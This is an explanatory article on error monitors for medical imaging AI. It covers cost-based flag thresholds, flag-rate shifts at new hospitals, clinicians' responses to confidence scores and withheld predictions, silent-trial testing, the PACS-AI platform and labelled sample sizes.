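A model's error rate can also depend on which output it gives. On the Veterans Affairs head CTs, 79% of the "bleed" outputs were wrong, compared with 0.7% of the "no bleed" outputs. With the same 80% and 20% rates, 94% of the flags on "bleed" outputs would be right, but only 3% of those on "no bleed" outputs. The ensembled monitoring model's false alarms follow a similar pattern at low prevalence. A hospital may therefore want a separate cut-off for each output.

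### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Let M be the cost of a missed error, R the cost of a needless review and p the probability that a prediction is wrong. If reviewers correct every error they are sent, a flag is worthwhile when:

p × M > (1 − p) × R, or p > R / (R + M)

If a missed error is as bad as 20 needless reviews, the hospital should flag every prediction with more than a 4.8% chance of being wrong. If it is as bad as five, the threshold rises to 17%.

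This rule needs a calibrated probability of error, but many scores, such as distances, only rank the predictions. With those scores, the hospital can compare several cut-offs on labelled cases. The table compares cut-offs for a hypothetical monitor, with 50 errors in 1,000 predictions, and expresses the harm from each as an equivalent number of needless reviews.

| Cut-off | Errors caught | False flags | Total cost if a missed error costs 5 | Total cost if a missed error costs 20 |
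| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No flags | 0 | 0 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Strict | 20 | 19 | 169 | 619 |
| Medium | 30 | 76 | 176 | 476 |
| Loose | 40 | 190 | 240 | 390 |
| Very loose | 45 | 380 | 405 | 480 |

The strict cut-off has the lowest total cost if each missed error costs 5, and the loose one does if each costs 20. But if the primary model makes only 10 errors and each missed error costs 20, the total cost is 238 with the loose cut-off and 200 with no monitor.

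Reviewers don't correct every flagged error, which makes each flag less useful. If they correct half, a missed error weighted 20 should be weighted 10 in the formula, which raises the threshold from 4.8% to 9%.

### Why the flag rate changes in a new hospital

A threshold that works on research data can fail completely on new patients. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. The team set the primary model's threshold to identify 90% of the kidneys that would need surgery, because missing one could be especially harmful. On the original test data, the model had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%.

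In a silent trial in 2020, the model at the same threshold marked every kidney as needing surgery, so sensitivity was 100% and specificity 0%. AUROC had fallen from 0.90 to 0.50. The main cause was a difference in file format, as the training images were JPEGs and the trial images were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised AUROC to 0.85, but specificity at the old threshold was still only 32%.

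The share of patients a monitor flags can shift in the same way. Suppose distances to the training data are normally distributed and the cut-off flags the 5% of familiar patients who lie furthest away. If a new scanner raises every distance by one standard deviation, the same cut-off flags 26% of patients.

In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) measured such changes for three health models. They set a Mahalanobis distance threshold that accepted 95% of familiar cases, then applied it to data from other sources.

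| Model | New data | Share flagged | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin lesions | Another image collection | 10% | 92% | 74% |
| Lung sounds | Recordings from another stethoscope | 46% | 79% | 2% |
| Parkinson's tremor | Healthy people imitating tremor | 98% | 82% | 27% |

The flag rate did not follow the error rate. The skin model was wrong about 26% of the new images, so a monitor that flagged 10% of them could catch at most 39% of the errors. (The lung model's 2% is far below guessing, which suggests a mismatch in the labels or recordings as well as an unfamiliar stethoscope.)

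A hospital can correct the flag rate without labels by running the monitor on a few hundred of its own patients and picking the cut-off that flags as many cases as its staff can review. It still needs labels to measure how many errors those flags catch.

### How confidence scores affect trust and decisions

Park and colleagues also tested how people respond to a score based on distance from the training data. They recruited 192 members of the public through an online job site and showed each person 24 imaginary results from the three models. Half the results came with a "confidence score" from 0 to 100. Participants rated how much they trusted each result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

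High confidence scores raised participants' trust and low scores reduced it, but the scores had less effect on their willingness to act. Participants also learned fairly well which inputs would get a high score, especially with images. However, they had nothing at stake, and the study did not measure whether their decisions were right.

The score's name could also mislead patients, who might reasonably take a score of 90 to mean a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis. Every case within the 95% limit gets a score of 90 or more, so about 90% of the new skin images would score at least 90 with the Mahalanobis distance, although the model classified only 74% of them correctly.

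Clinicians also become more cautious when an AI reports low confidence. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 American professionals, most of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images with help from an AI that was 81% accurate. When the AI's highest class probability was below 90%, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when it showed no probability.

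Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that high confidence led to over-reliance, citing a 1.5-percentage-point drop in diagnostic accuracy, but the evidence is weak. High confidence did not significantly increase trust or agreement. The results table also marks the 1.5-point drop as significant but an 8.7-point drop with low confidence as not significant, which may be a reporting error. Everyone saw the AI without probabilities first, so practice, tiredness or harder images could explain some of the differences.

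Other work is more favourable. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which medical AI improved diagnostic accuracy more when it showed its confidence. It also cites 2024 work by Marusich and colleagues, which found that uncertainty estimates can reduce over-reliance if designers present them carefully.

A score may be more useful if it comes with a reason. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, train a second network to reconstruct each input from the primary model's embedding. Poor reconstruction suggests that the patient is unlike the training data, and the method shows which features contributed most to the uncertainty. For one wrong lung cancer prediction, the main contributor was the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist replied that the model needed data on how much the man smoked, which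 a doctor can ask him.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five medical experts, who judged nine predictions about blood cells. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses even though they could see an uncertainty score. But half of those responses were to wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where the score encouraged agreement. The study also had no comparison without scores, so it can't show whether they helped. Adding the explanations mostly raised confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong ones with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty.

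### Withholding a doubtful prediction

A monitor can hide a doubtful prediction instead of attaching a warning. Researchers often assume that clinicians then decide as well as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

Each clinician read nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases had no AI predictions. For the other six, one randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The table covers only the conditions for which this monitor would withhold the prediction.

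| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra omissions. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Or the diagnoses the AI did show may have come to mind more easily.

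Omissions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

This monitor was nearly perfect because the researchers used the correct answers to decide what to hide. A real one would miss some errors and hide more correct predictions. On the other hand, the clinicians were answering an online survey, and they might take more care with real patients.

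### Errors without a flag and flags without an error

Clinicians may also trust a prediction too much because the monitor didn't flag it. Wrong AI advice can have a large effect even without a monitor. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI assessment. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

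Suppose radiologists catch 30 of a model's 50 errors without a monitor. With the monitor from the first table, they might catch 36 of the 40 flagged errors. Even if they relax on unflagged scans and catch only 2 of the other 10 errors, the total rises to 38. But if frequent false flags also make them careless and they catch only 28 of the flagged errors, the total is 30, the same as without the monitor.

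*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that false alarms often cause people to stop using an automated aid. At the Veterans Affairs programme's volume of 137 head CTs a day, a monitor with the rates in the first table would raise about 32 flags a day, 26 of them false, if 5% of predictions were wrong. None of the four user studies lasted long enough to show whether clinicians would still read such flags after several months; the online study by Park and colleagues, for instance, took 15 minutes.

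*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on an AI's wrong answers if they have to make their own decision before seeing them. A radiologist could read the scan first and then open the AI's result and any flag. This wouldn't work for products that move urgent scans up the reading list, since the scan's position already reveals the result.

### A local test, step by step

A hospital can find out how a monitor performs on its own patients before any clinician sees a flag.

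1. Fix the version of the primary model and of the monitor. If either changes halfway through, the results describe a mixture of two systems.
2. Run both as a silent trial on consecutive patients, including those with poor or misrouted scans.
3. Establish the correct answer for a random sample of flagged and unflagged cases. Staff who check only flagged cases would find 40 errors in the first example and never learn about the other 10.
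4. Count the errors caught and the false flags, separately for missed disease, false alarms and each patient group.
5. Set the threshold from the costs, then check it on later patients, because a threshold usually looks best on the cases used to choose it.
6. Decide who acts on a flag, how soon, and what happens if that person disagrees with the AI. COMPOSER's alerts, for example, apparently give nurses no sign that the system has withheld a prediction.
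7. Repeat the test after an update to the model, the monitor or the scanner. Between tests, a control chart of the weekly flag rate can show that something has changed.

Silent trials often leave out the third step. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the AI's outputs against correct answers established in the clinic. The review found no formal guidelines for running these trials. Its corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, calls this lack of guidelines "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

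*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using the silent trial to record how often patients fall outside the group a model supports, which gives an early idea of how many flags to expect. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* calls for hospitals to define in advance how uncertain outputs and unusable scans will be reviewed.

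A silent trial can't directly show whether flags change clinicians' decisions or workload, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, so the hospital would still need a live comparison with and without flags.

### PACS-AI at the Montreal Heart Institute

The open-source platform PACS-AI runs imaging models inside a hospital's own network and supports many of these steps. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's use at six Canadian hospitals, four of which mainly analyse past cases. At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models run on every coronary angiogram, an X-ray video of the heart's arteries.

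Keeping a model's version fixed also means keeping its software fixed. The team found that different versions of a common software library processed images differently and changed the results, so they now package each model with the software it needs and ten benchmark examinations. Before using the model, a hospital has to reproduce the developers' predictions on all ten. The model then goes through a silent trial.

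Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the platform started 607 analyses of 413 studies and completed 515. The other 92 failed because the study did not contain the kind of video the models need. The worklist shows the reason whenever a model doesn't run, so clinicians are less likely to mistake a missing result for a normal one.

Clinicians can rate each result. Over 13 weeks they rated 14.9% of the reports, and 498 of the 638 ratings (78.1%) were positive. In 41 of the 140 negative ratings, clinicians said the model had missed something clinically relevant. Kadoury and colleagues warn that these ratings give a biased estimate of accuracy, because clinicians review flagged cases and cases with conflicting results more often than others. Asking clinicians to rate a random sample as well would reduce this bias.

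The results for DeepRV, one of the models that detects poor function of the heart's right ventricle, show why a hospital should count errors separately for each output and patient group. Its negative results were right 95.8% of the time and its positive results only 27.7%, so Kadoury and colleagues recommend it for ruling the problem out. Its AUROC was 0.80 in internal testing but 0.55 for patients whose heart attack came from a blocked right coronary artery.

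PACS-AI can send low-confidence cases to a person for review, but Kadoury and colleagues don't report how many errors this catches. They also have no results yet on whether the platform improves patients' health. If a model's performance in some group falls below a set limit, the platform returns the model to silent testing. If the problem persists, the hospital goes back to an earlier version.

### How many labelled cases the test needs

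At a 5% error rate, 1,000 labelled cases contain about 50 errors. If the monitor catches 40 of them, its estimated detection rate is 80%, and the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.11

The true share of errors the monitor catches could therefore be from about 69% to 91%. The same sample has 950 correct predictions, enough to estimate a 20% false flag rate to within about 2.5 points, so a hospital learns how many needless reviews a monitor causes much sooner than how many errors it misses.

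| Error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Margin for an 80% detection rate | Cases needed for a 5-point margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100 | 8 points | 2,460 |
| 5% | 50 | 11 points | 4,920 |
| 1% | 10 | 25 points | 24,600 |

Results for patient groups are even less certain because some groups had very few obstructed kidneys. After retraining their kidney model, Kwong and colleagues ran a second silent trial with 711 kidney observations from 202 patients. They report a sensitivity above 90% in every group they could measure and take this as support for the model's safety. Only six of the obstructed kidneys belonged to girls. The model detected all six, and the paper gives a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, but a standard exact calculation gives 54% to 100%. For infants with both kidneys swollen, the 100% sensitivity is based on a single obstructed kidney.

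Most of the uncertainty is about the errors the monitor missed, so labelling every flagged case doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 predictions, an error rate of 5% and enough staff time to label 2,000 cases. If staff label all 1,150 flagged cases and 850 unflagged ones, the margin of error for the detection rate is about 10 percentage points. If they label a random sample of 2,000 cases instead, it is about 8 points.

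Storing labelled scans saves work when a vendor updates a product, because staff can run the new version on them. After a change of scanner, staff need to collect and label new scans.

Hospitals that use the same model version could also pool their cases. With PACS-AI, several hospitals can run identical copies of a model on their own archives without sending images elsewhere. But Kadoury and colleagues caution that performance varies between sites, so the monitor can fail at one hospital even when the pooled result is good. Each hospital can at least check its own false flag rate, since 300 correct predictions are enough to estimate a rate of 20% to within about 5 percentage points.
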